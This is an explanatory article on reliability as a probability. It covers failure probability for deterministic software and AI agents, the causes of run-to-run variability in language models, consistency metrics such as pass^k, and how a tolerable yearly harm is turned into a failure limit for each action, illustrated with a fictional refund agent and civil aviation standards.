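# Reliability as a probability: estimating rare failures in AI systems and in deterministic software

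## What it means to give software a failure probability

Software reliability is the branch of engineering that studies how often programs fail in use and how to measure this. Its basic quantity is the probability that a system does what its users require, over a stated period or on a stated request, under stated conditions. Engineers developed this approach for hardware, whose parts break at random, and have applied it to programs since the 1970s. It also suits AI models, which can complete a task once and fail at the same task an hour later.

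Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, gets the amount due from an ordinary program called the refund calculator, and initiates the payment. The shop and all its numbers are fictional. A failure here is any request that leaves the customer with something other than what the shop's policy grants: too much, too little, or the right sum twice.

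### Faults stay put, inputs vary

The refund calculator is deterministic, so given the same order and the same starting state, it always returns the same amount. On each order it is either right or wrong, and that won't change until someone changes the code. Newcomers to the field often ask how probability can apply to such software, according to *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000), a survey by two specialists in assessing critical software.

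The meaning of a software failure probability depends on the difference between a fault and a failure, which everyday speech runs together. A fault is a defect in the program, such as a line of code that ignores gift cards. A failure is an event in which the program does not do what someone required of it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the two, meaning a wrong value inside the system that may not reach the user. The paper calls a fault dormant while it produces no error.

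Reliability engineers often describe software failures as "systematic" and hardware failures as "random". Littlewood and Strigini apply the word "systematic" only to the way a fault turns into a failure. A program that failed on an input yesterday will fail on the same input today. But the series of failures a user sees over months depends on which inputs arrive and when, which nobody can predict. Nobody knows which inputs will cause failures either, since a developer who knew could repair the fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the mathematics of reliability fits software no better and no worse than it fits hardware and people.

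Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM products. In each product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate, because a program with hundreds of faults can run almost without failure while another with a single fault fails every day.

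### One program, two failure rates

How often a fault causes a failure depends on who is using the program. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the operational profile as the inputs a program receives in use, together with their relative frequencies. Suppose the refund calculator has two faults. It refunds the whole price to the bank card when the customer paid partly with a gift card, and it refunds the delivery charge twice when the order came in two parcels. No order meets both conditions, and the calculator gets all other orders right.

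| Kind of order | Result | Household customers, per 10,000 requests | Business customers, per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid partly by gift card | Failure | 20 | 1 |
| Came in two parcels | Failure | 5 | 300 |
| All others | Success | 9,975 | 9,699 |
| **Failure rate** | | **0.25%** | **3.01%** |

Business customers encounter failures twelve times as often as households do, even though the code is the same. The two groups would also disagree about which fault to fix first, because fixing the gift-card fault removes four fifths of the households' failures but almost none of the business customers'.

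The calculation behind the table has a simple general form, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also takes as its starting point. Write Q(x) for the probability that the next request is x, and v(x) for a score that is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

probability of failure on a request = Σ Q(x) · v(x),

where the sum runs over all possible requests. The code determines v and the users determine Q. If 95% of the shop's requests come from households, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.25% + 0.05 × 3.01%, or about 0.39%. Should the business share grow from 5% to 25%, the rate rises to 0.94%, although nobody has touched the program.

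Software that is dependable in one environment can fail in another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable on that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Littlewood makes the same point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without an operational profile.

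### The objection that software is simply right or wrong

Some practitioners reject the whole approach. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) hold that the reliability of a piece of software is either 1 or 0. They give examples of programs whose past runs don't predict their future ones. One program adds 1 on every run to a counter that can hold numbers up to 65,535, so it works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

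Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-day case is a textbook mistake, because if the date affects the program, testers have to sample the dates on which people will use it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, adds that a probability is meaningless without a defined trial, which has a known starting state, an input and an outcome. If the operator resets the memory before each run, the counter is harmless; otherwise its value is part of the input and belongs in the profile.

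The replies seem right in principle. Both examples involve an operational profile that was too narrow, and neither shows that a properly drawn one would mislead. But Daniels and Tudor also warn that it is very hard to identify everything a program depends on. This difficulty remains, because a tester who doesn't know that the date matters won't think to sample dates.

The simplest model assumes that every demand has the same probability of failure and that no outcome affects the next. These assumptions must be justified for each application. Littlewood and Strigini defend them for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, because demands may be a year apart. Standards bodies have not agreed on how to assess software reliability. Daniels and Tudor report that RTCA, which publishes the aviation software standard DO-178C, found that the available methods of predicting reliability from development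 data did not deserve confidence. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing.

### Chance and ignorance

The table above contains everything there is to know about the refund calculator, but the shop still cannot tell whether the next request will fail. This uncertainty is due to chance and is called aleatory. Assessors of real software seldom have such a table, so they are also unsure of the failure rate itself. That uncertainty is due to ignorance and is called epistemic. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the difference with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Someone who suspects that it is biased is also unsure of the proportion of heads, but can reduce that uncertainty by tossing the coin many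 times.

The same failure probability can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one assessor is certain that a program fails on 1 request in 1,000, while another thinks it equally likely that the program has no faults or that it fails on 1 request in 500. Both put the probability of failure on the next request at 1 in 1,000. Over the next thousand requests, however, the first assessor sees a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the second sees a 43% chance (half of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If those thousand requests pass without a failure, the first assessor's estimate of the failure rate stays the same, while the second should now be 88% sure that the program is faultless.

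The doubtful assessor's reasoning shows how the "1 or 0" view fits within the theory. A program either has faults or has none, and an assessor who does not know which can assign a probability to each possibility. Littlewood and Rushby do this for backup systems they call "possibly perfect", which are so simple that they may contain no fault that matters.

Careful reliability claims keep the two uncertainties separate. In Musa and Ackerman's model sentence, engineers state, at a given level of confidence, that a program has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure. The 0.995 describes the chance of a failure-free run, while the confidence level describes how well the testing supports that figure. Without the confidence level, a reader could not tell whether the figure came from a week of testing or a year.

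### Per request, per hour, per mission, or share of time

A requirement also needs a unit, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that choosing one takes thought. For a system that acts only when called on, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a single request drawn from its normal use. The software-based system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than 1 in 1,000.

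Flight-control software runs continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. (The figure implies that each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year.) Since an airliner has many critical systems, they do not find the requirement unreasonable.

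When software is used in separate periods, such as flights, one can state the probability of completing a mission without failure. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and Musa and Ackerman's probability of 0.995 over 1,000 hours corresponds to about 5 failures per million hours. But the rate is often not constant. Safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a limit per flight for these systems. A constant hourly rate would give one long flight the same risk as several short ones of the same total length, although the short ones involve more take-offs and landings.

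Availability is the share of time in which a system is ready to give correct service. AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches were out of service for less than 2 hours in 40 years, which Littlewood and Strigini convert to an unavailability of 5.7 in a million. Availability does not show how the downtime is distributed. A planned American air traffic control system was allowed 3 seconds of downtime a year, which could mean one outage of 3 seconds or thirty of a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini judge that many short outages would probably be more dangerous for air traffic.

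For refunds, it is sensible to measure failures per request, because an hourly rate would mostly measure how busy the shop is. If the calculator fails on 0.39% of requests, it fails about once every five hours at 50 requests an hour and about twice an hour in a January rush of 500 requests an hour, even though the probability of failure per request is the same.

### What an AI model changes, and what a guarantee changes

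For the calculator, v(x) is always 0 or 1. An AI model may handle a customer's message correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, because of how models produce output and how computers run them. For the model, v(x) is therefore a probability between 0 and 1, and the rest of the formula stays the same. If 2% of messages mention two orders, and the agent fails on 3 in 10 attempts at them, those messages add 0.6 percentage points to its failure rate. One correct run of the agent shows only that it can succeed, whereas one correct run of the calculator on a given order, from a given state, shows that it will handle that case correctly for as long as the code and the machine stay the same.

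The lack of a complete specification is perhaps the harder problem. The rules for calculating a refund might fit on a page, but nobody can list the right response to every message a customer could write. Littlewood and Strigini considered a milder version of this problem and concluded that a program with vague and largely unstated requirements can have a reliability if one defines failure by the system's effect on its user. The definition of a failed refund given above follows that advice, but it requires somebody to judge borderline cases, such as a partial refund for a worn jacket, and two judges may differ. Ordinary software has this problem too. The National Research Council committee thought that situations a specification omits or gets wrong cause far more system failures than simple coding errors do.

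Database transactions and proofs can guarantee that a particular failure never happens, rather than estimate its probability. If the shop records the refund and the new order status in one database transaction, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all, then no request leaves one record without the other. A machine-checked proof that the calculator meets its specification likewise covers every order, including those no tester imagined. In the formula, v(x) is 0 for every x that the guarantee covers, so the sum is 0 for any operational profile.

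The assumptions may still be wrong. The disk may not keep what the database wrote to it, or the specification may not describe the policy the shop had in mind. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini described a cautious way to account for this, by estimating how often the assumptions break and counting every such occasion as a failure. By this method, if the assumptions break on 1 request in 10,000, the strongest claim that even a flawless proof can support is at most 1 failure in 10,000 requests.

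## Why the same AI model can pass and then fail the same task

The shop's agent can respond differently to two identical refund requests. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model and from the tools and web pages the agent uses.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one such step for a customer-support agent that has received the words "refund order please". Their toy vocabulary has only four tokens, each standing for an action. A token with score zᵢ has the probability

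pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that determines how much of the probability goes to lower-scoring tokens.

| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
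| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With the same scores, this agent would deny about 1 request in 50 outright at temperature 1 and about 1 in 13 at temperature 2.

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it uses to score the next one, so a different token early on can lead to a different tool call, whose result affects everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this with three coding models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings. They ran every combination ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

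Developers who want repeatable output usually set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token at each step. Developers can also keep the sampling but fix the seed, the number that determines which "random" draws the computer makes. With either method, the output repeats only if the model computes the same scores each time.

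### Rounding on a shared server

The scores can differ because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The same customer message can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour and a quiet one. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first.

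In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the model ran with new versions of the summing programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

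Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same batch of requests returns exactly the same outputs. This counts against a common earlier explanation, that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The variation appears random to each user because users can't see each other's requests. Under Ladkin's definition of a trial, the batch is part of the starting state, but the shop can't observe or control it.

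Making output repeatable slows a model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the method became an option in SGLang, a widely available program for running models. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, which may be why operators mostly keep this mode for debugging. A method in *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast summing programs and controls the shape of each batch instead. It ran 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant approach.

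*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips also change the answers, particularly in reasoning models, where a small early difference can alter a long chain of thought. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests one at a time, so that batching could not vary, and traced differences to the server's reuse of stored work from earlier requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still treated temperature-zero variation as an unsolved problem in everyday use.

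According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding is therefore most likely to change what an agent does where the model was already close to undecided.

Temperature zero did not make the coding agents noticeably steadier either. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread between runs did not shrink at temperature zero in any of their comparisons, and it grew in some. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten runs at temperature zero. Rounding may not explain all of this variation, since the coding tools could also have behaved differently from run to run.

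### Tools, web pages and timing

Even a model with repeatable output would behave differently if it received different information. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memories, live databases, the clock and calls that time out as sources of such differences. If the courier's web page changes from "in transit" to "delivered" between two attempts, the refund agent reads different text on the second attempt. A fixed seed does not prevent this, so a tester who wants to repeat a run exactly has to record the tools' responses and play them back.

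Timing alone can affect whether a model completes a task. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The usual software takes 2 to 3 seconds to return a screenshot after an action. A faster version took at most 28 milliseconds, so some screenshots showed the screen before a dialog box had opened. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs with the usual software and 40 with the faster version.

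Some changes in an agent's environment should change its answer. If a customer complains that a parcel never came, and it arrives an hour later, granting a refund may be right on an attempt made before the delivery and wrong on one made after it. Before counting the second result as inconsistent, the tester has to decide whether the task was still the same.

### Why a repeatable agent can still be wrong

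If the shop could remove all of this variation, the agent would either always succeed or always fail on a given message. Its failure rate would stay the same if it always failed on 3 in 10 of the messages that mention two orders, instead of failing on 3 in 10 attempts at each one. The only uncertainty would then be which messages arrive, as with the refund calculator.

Making a model's output repeatable can also raise its failure rate. Suppose a single token decides the outcome, and the wrong token has a probability of 60% on one message and 10% on another. Sampling at those probabilities fails 35% of the time on average. Always taking the likelier token fails every time on the first message and never on the second, which averages 50%. If the wrong token's probability on the first message were 40% instead, always taking the likelier token would eliminate failures on both messages. In experiments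 by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference.

A model can score consistently low. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one model scored 0.10 on all three runs, while another scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

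Repeatability is still useful because it lets an engineer reproduce a failure and check whether a repair worked. It also means that if the model handles an input correctly once, it will handle that exact input correctly again. But few customers write exactly the same message, so the shop learns less from one correct run of the model than from one correct run of the calculator, which processes many orders of the same form.

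### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

An average success rate does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or occasionally on any task. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its agent on 100 customer messages. System A always fails on the same 10 and succeeds on the other 90. System B has a 10% chance of failing on each message, independently of earlier attempts. After one run, both will have about 10 failures. A second run will show the difference, because A will fail on the same 10 messages again, while B will fail on only about one message in both runs.

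To describe the difference, let pᵢ be the probability of success on task i. The average of pᵢ over all tasks is the ordinary success rate, which is 0.90 for both systems. The probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed is

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵢᵏ.

For A, pᵢ is 1 on 90 tasks and 0 on 10, so pass^k is 0.90 for every k. For B, pᵢ is 0.9 on every task, so pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, calculated as the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ across tasks.

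| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two attempts both succeed (pass^2) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Eight attempts all succeed (pass^8) | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| At least one of two succeeds (pass@2) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| At least one of three succeeds (pass@3) | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Retrying helps only System B. If the shop can tell that an attempt failed and can safely start again, a second attempt cuts B's failures from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. System A will fail on the same ten messages however often it tries, so the shop needs to repair it or add a rule that sends such messages to a member of staff.

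These systems are the two extremes. Any agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 between 0.43, when every task is equally likely to fail, and 0.90, when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

A and B fail equally often, even though A has the higher pass^8. If eight different messages are drawn at random from the 100, either system has a 0.43 chance of handling all eight correctly. Pass^8 matters when the same case comes up repeatedly, because B may give one customer a refund and deny it to another in the same position.

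Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of m runs succeeded on a task, the standard estimate is the share of sets of k runs, chosen from those m, that contain only successes. For a task with 4 successes in 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

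Real agents fall between A and B. The table shows Bjarnason and colleagues' results for the coding agents, run at the temperatures their developers recommend, and Aggarwal and colleagues' results from repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra with the usual software.

| Agent and type of task | One attempt | All five succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, programming | 34.4% | 15.5% | 52.9% |
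| Devstral-2, programming | 63.5% | 49.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop computer | 87.2% | 84.0% | 88.0% |

If DeepSWE-preview behaved like B, with the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all five attempts on only 0.5% of tasks and in at least one attempt on 88%. Evidently, it nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails many others. GPT-6 Astra is almost a pure case of A. It solved 42 of its 50 tasks in every attempt, 2 in four out of five attempts, and 6 in none.

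Other recent tests found much less consistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 often exceeded 20 percentage points.

### A study of 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model five times on every task from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing and work with files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. They set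 the temperature to zero for all models except reasoning models, which do not offer that setting and ran with their defaults.

The study calculates outcome consistency as

the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. System A would score 1. System B would score 0.64 if its success probabilities were known exactly, but about 0.71 on average from five runs, because 59% of its tasks would happen to succeed all five times. The measure is therefore somewhat generous to inconsistent agents. An error in the preprint's formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so its figures, which ranged from 30% to 75%, are out of date.

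Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study. The least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time, but its consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten others because it fails so regularly. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of approaching a task. They attribute the variation at temperature zero to rounding and similar causes, but the GAIA tasks used the live web, so changes in web pages may have contributed too.

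To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each instruction five times, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. They divided the success rate on these versions by the original rate and capped the result at 1. Scores on the leaderboard range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes when instructions were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA, where reading the question slightly differently can lead to an entirely different web search. The researchers also introduced faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls, and most models handled these well.

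The rewording did not always preserve the task. One question in the paper is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one reworded version names Paris instead. Because of the cap, chance variation also lowers the score a little even if wording has no effect. But neither problem seems large enough to explain why some models lost so much more than others.

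Sensitivity to wording matters more for the refund agent than it would in a laboratory, because customers word the same request in different ways. Testing one phrasing of each request gives little evidence of how the agent will handle the others.

### Whether better models make the question go away

The study's main finding is that reliability improved less than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily, while the overall reliability score rose slightly on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. This score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude the success rate, so the score does not measure reliability as engineers define it, the probability of working without failure. They acknowledge the difference and argue that the classical definition does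 not yet fit agents, which lack a settled definition of failure and a fixed operational profile. By the classical definition, the newer models are more reliable because they fail less often.

The comparison between the accuracy and reliability trends also depends on their scales. Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the lowest overall reliability score is already 0.69, which leaves less room for improvement. The finding that consistency improved little is easier to interpret than this comparison.

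The researchers acknowledge that they used two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and that other people might reasonably choose different measures. They also warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. This problem may be small, since temperature zero did not reduce the spread in the coding experiments.

A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but think current models are too far from that point for it to matter. Yet the objection also applies to models that occasionally fail. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^8 of at least 0.92, however its failures are distributed. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that high-stakes autonomous work needs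 success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach them. They admit that a straight-line projection of their reliability score would reach 100% in about three years, but expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Newer models may already be more consistent. On 25 November 2026 the newest models on Princeton's tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. By the study's formula, GPT-6 Astra's desktop results give an outcome consistency of 0.97, well above the tracker's highest score of 0.87. The tasks are different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that consistency can improve a great deal while an agent still fails on more than a tenth of its attempts. Nearly all of Astra's failures came from six tasks that it never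 completed, and more attempts would not have helped with those. Aggarwal and colleagues used the same instructions in every run, so their results don't show how the model would handle reworded instructions.

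## From a tolerable number of failures to a limit on each action

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how much harm its failures cause and how many chances it has to fail. Engineers therefore start from the harm an organisation could accept in a year and work back to a limit on the probability of failure for each task and each action. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same approach for an industrial plant, where the safety goal for the whole plant determines how dependable its computers must be.

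### The refund agent's limit

The shop must first name the failure it cares about most. So far, a failed refund has meant any outcome other than the one the shop's policy grants, so a slightly short refund counts the same as one sent to a stranger. From here on, a serious failure means the agent pays money to someone other than the customer who paid for the order.

Most of the agent's errors are much less serious. If it mistypes an order number, gets an error message and tries again, nobody loses anything. If it hands an easy case to staff, the shop loses a few minutes. Paying the right customer the wrong amount is a failure, but the shop can usually correct it with a second payment, whereas a stranger may keep the money. Borderline cases need a written rule. A refund to the customer's own new card is harmless if the old card has expired, but a refund to a relative's card may not be. The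 US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) lists a clear definition of failure as part of a reliability specification, along with the conditions of use and the period covered.

The next number is the exposure, meaning how many chances the agent has to fail. The shop handles 100,000 refund cases a year and the agent takes 20 actions on each, so the exposure is 2 million actions a year.

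The owners then decide how many serious failures they could tolerate. Zero is the natural answer, but no agent with any chance of failing can promise it, and it leaves nothing to divide. A comparison with the people who do the work now may help. Littlewood and Strigini point out that surgery by humans goes wrong often enough for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk in many cases. If the shop's staff used to misdirect three refunds a year, one a year would be an improvement. Suppose the owners settle on one. Then

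1 failure ÷ 100,000 cases = 1 in 100,000 per case, and

1 in 100,000 ÷ 20 actions = 5 in 10 million per action.

"One a year" is a long-run average. At exactly this rate, a given year has a 37% chance of no serious failure and a 26% chance of two or more. If the owners want a 90% chance of a year without a serious failure, the limit becomes about 1 in 950,000 per case, nearly ten times as strict.

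The requirement is the limit per case, and the limit per action depends on how the developers divide each case into actions. If the agent did the same job in 10 longer actions, each could fail twice as often. Both limits halve if the number of cases doubles.

Dividing the limit equally among the actions is the simplest method, and one of several the handbook lists. But most of the agent's actions can't send money to the wrong person. If only four of the 20 can, including identifying the customer and choosing the payee, the shop could allow each of those four a failure rate of 2.5 in a million.

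### How failures add up over a chain

A chain is a series of actions that must all succeed for the task to succeed, unless something repairs the failures. If each action fails with probability p, the first succeeds with probability 1 − p. The first two both succeed with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and every further action multiplies the result by 1 − p again. Over n actions,

probability that the chain succeeds = (1 − p)ⁿ.

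The Department of Defense traces this rule to the German engineers who worked on the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. Its general form multiplies the success probabilities of parts that may differ.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models and states its assumptions: every step has the same chance of success, no step affects another, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. The refund agent could break all three. Interpreting an angry message is harder than looking up an order number. If the agent picks the wrong customer at its third action, many later actions will be wrong too. It may also notice the mistake before it pays the refund. Unequal steps are easy to handle by multiplying their separate probabilities,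 but the other two assumptions have to be tested by experiment, and the paper's tests show that models depart from both.

When np is small, the probability that the chain fails is close to np. For the refund agent, this is 20 × 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000, which is why simple division worked above. The approximation is too high because it counts a chain twice if two of its actions fail. The difference hardly matters at np = 0.01, where the true probability is 0.995%. But for 100 actions with a 1% failure rate each, np is much too high, giving 100% when the true probability is 63%.

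The error is always on the safe side, even if failures are not independent. If the agent's 2 million actions contain one serious failure a year on average, then on average at most one case a year contains a serious failure, and fewer do if failures cluster. The shop's limit per action therefore holds, provided that p is the average rate in real cases. This condition matters because an action that rarely fails in a short test may fail more often in the middle of a long case.

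To find the limit per action for a desired chain success R, one turns the formula round:

p = 1 − R^(1/n).

For 99% success over 1,000 actions, p must be about 1 in 100,000. The table shows how quickly success falls at higher rates.

| Failure rate per action | Success over 20 actions | Over 100 actions | Over 1,000 actions | Actions until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
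| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% | about 69,300 |

An agent that gets 99% of its actions right would finish just over a third of its 100-action tasks. Raising its success rate per action to 99.5% would double the length of task it completes half the time, from 69 actions to 138. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore falsely suggest that progress is slowing, because a gain of half a percentage point looks small.

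### What an extra nine means

Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines, so 99.9% is "three nines". Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. In 100,000 cases, an agent with two nines fails 1,000 times, one with three fails 100 times, one with four fails 10 times, and one with five fails once. The shop therefore needs five nines per case, counting only serious failures. These steps look small as percentages, since going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points, but that change removes nine out of every ten failures.

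Later nines usually take more work than earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from debugging a military-style command and control system, whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one improves the program less.

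### Civil aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers identify the ways an aircraft's systems could fail, which the FAA calls failure conditions, and classify each by its effects. The class determines how often that condition may occur.

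| Class | Effect on people, apart from the flight crew | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These limits are orders of magnitude, and for the two strictest classes a calculated rate up to three times the limit can still comply. Manufacturers normally calculate the hourly rate by dividing the probability of failure on a flight of average length by that length in hours, so the rate accounts for the riskier minutes of take-off and landing.

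The billion came from the same kind of division as the shop's limit. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the supersonic airliner Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the design of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. It was impractical to check that total by adding up every hazard, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

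The limit therefore applies to each condition, not to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the 1 in 10 chance of a failure, for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, for a single condition. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, all occurring exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average over that period. The FAA states that the figures are not goals for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have had an acceptable safety record.

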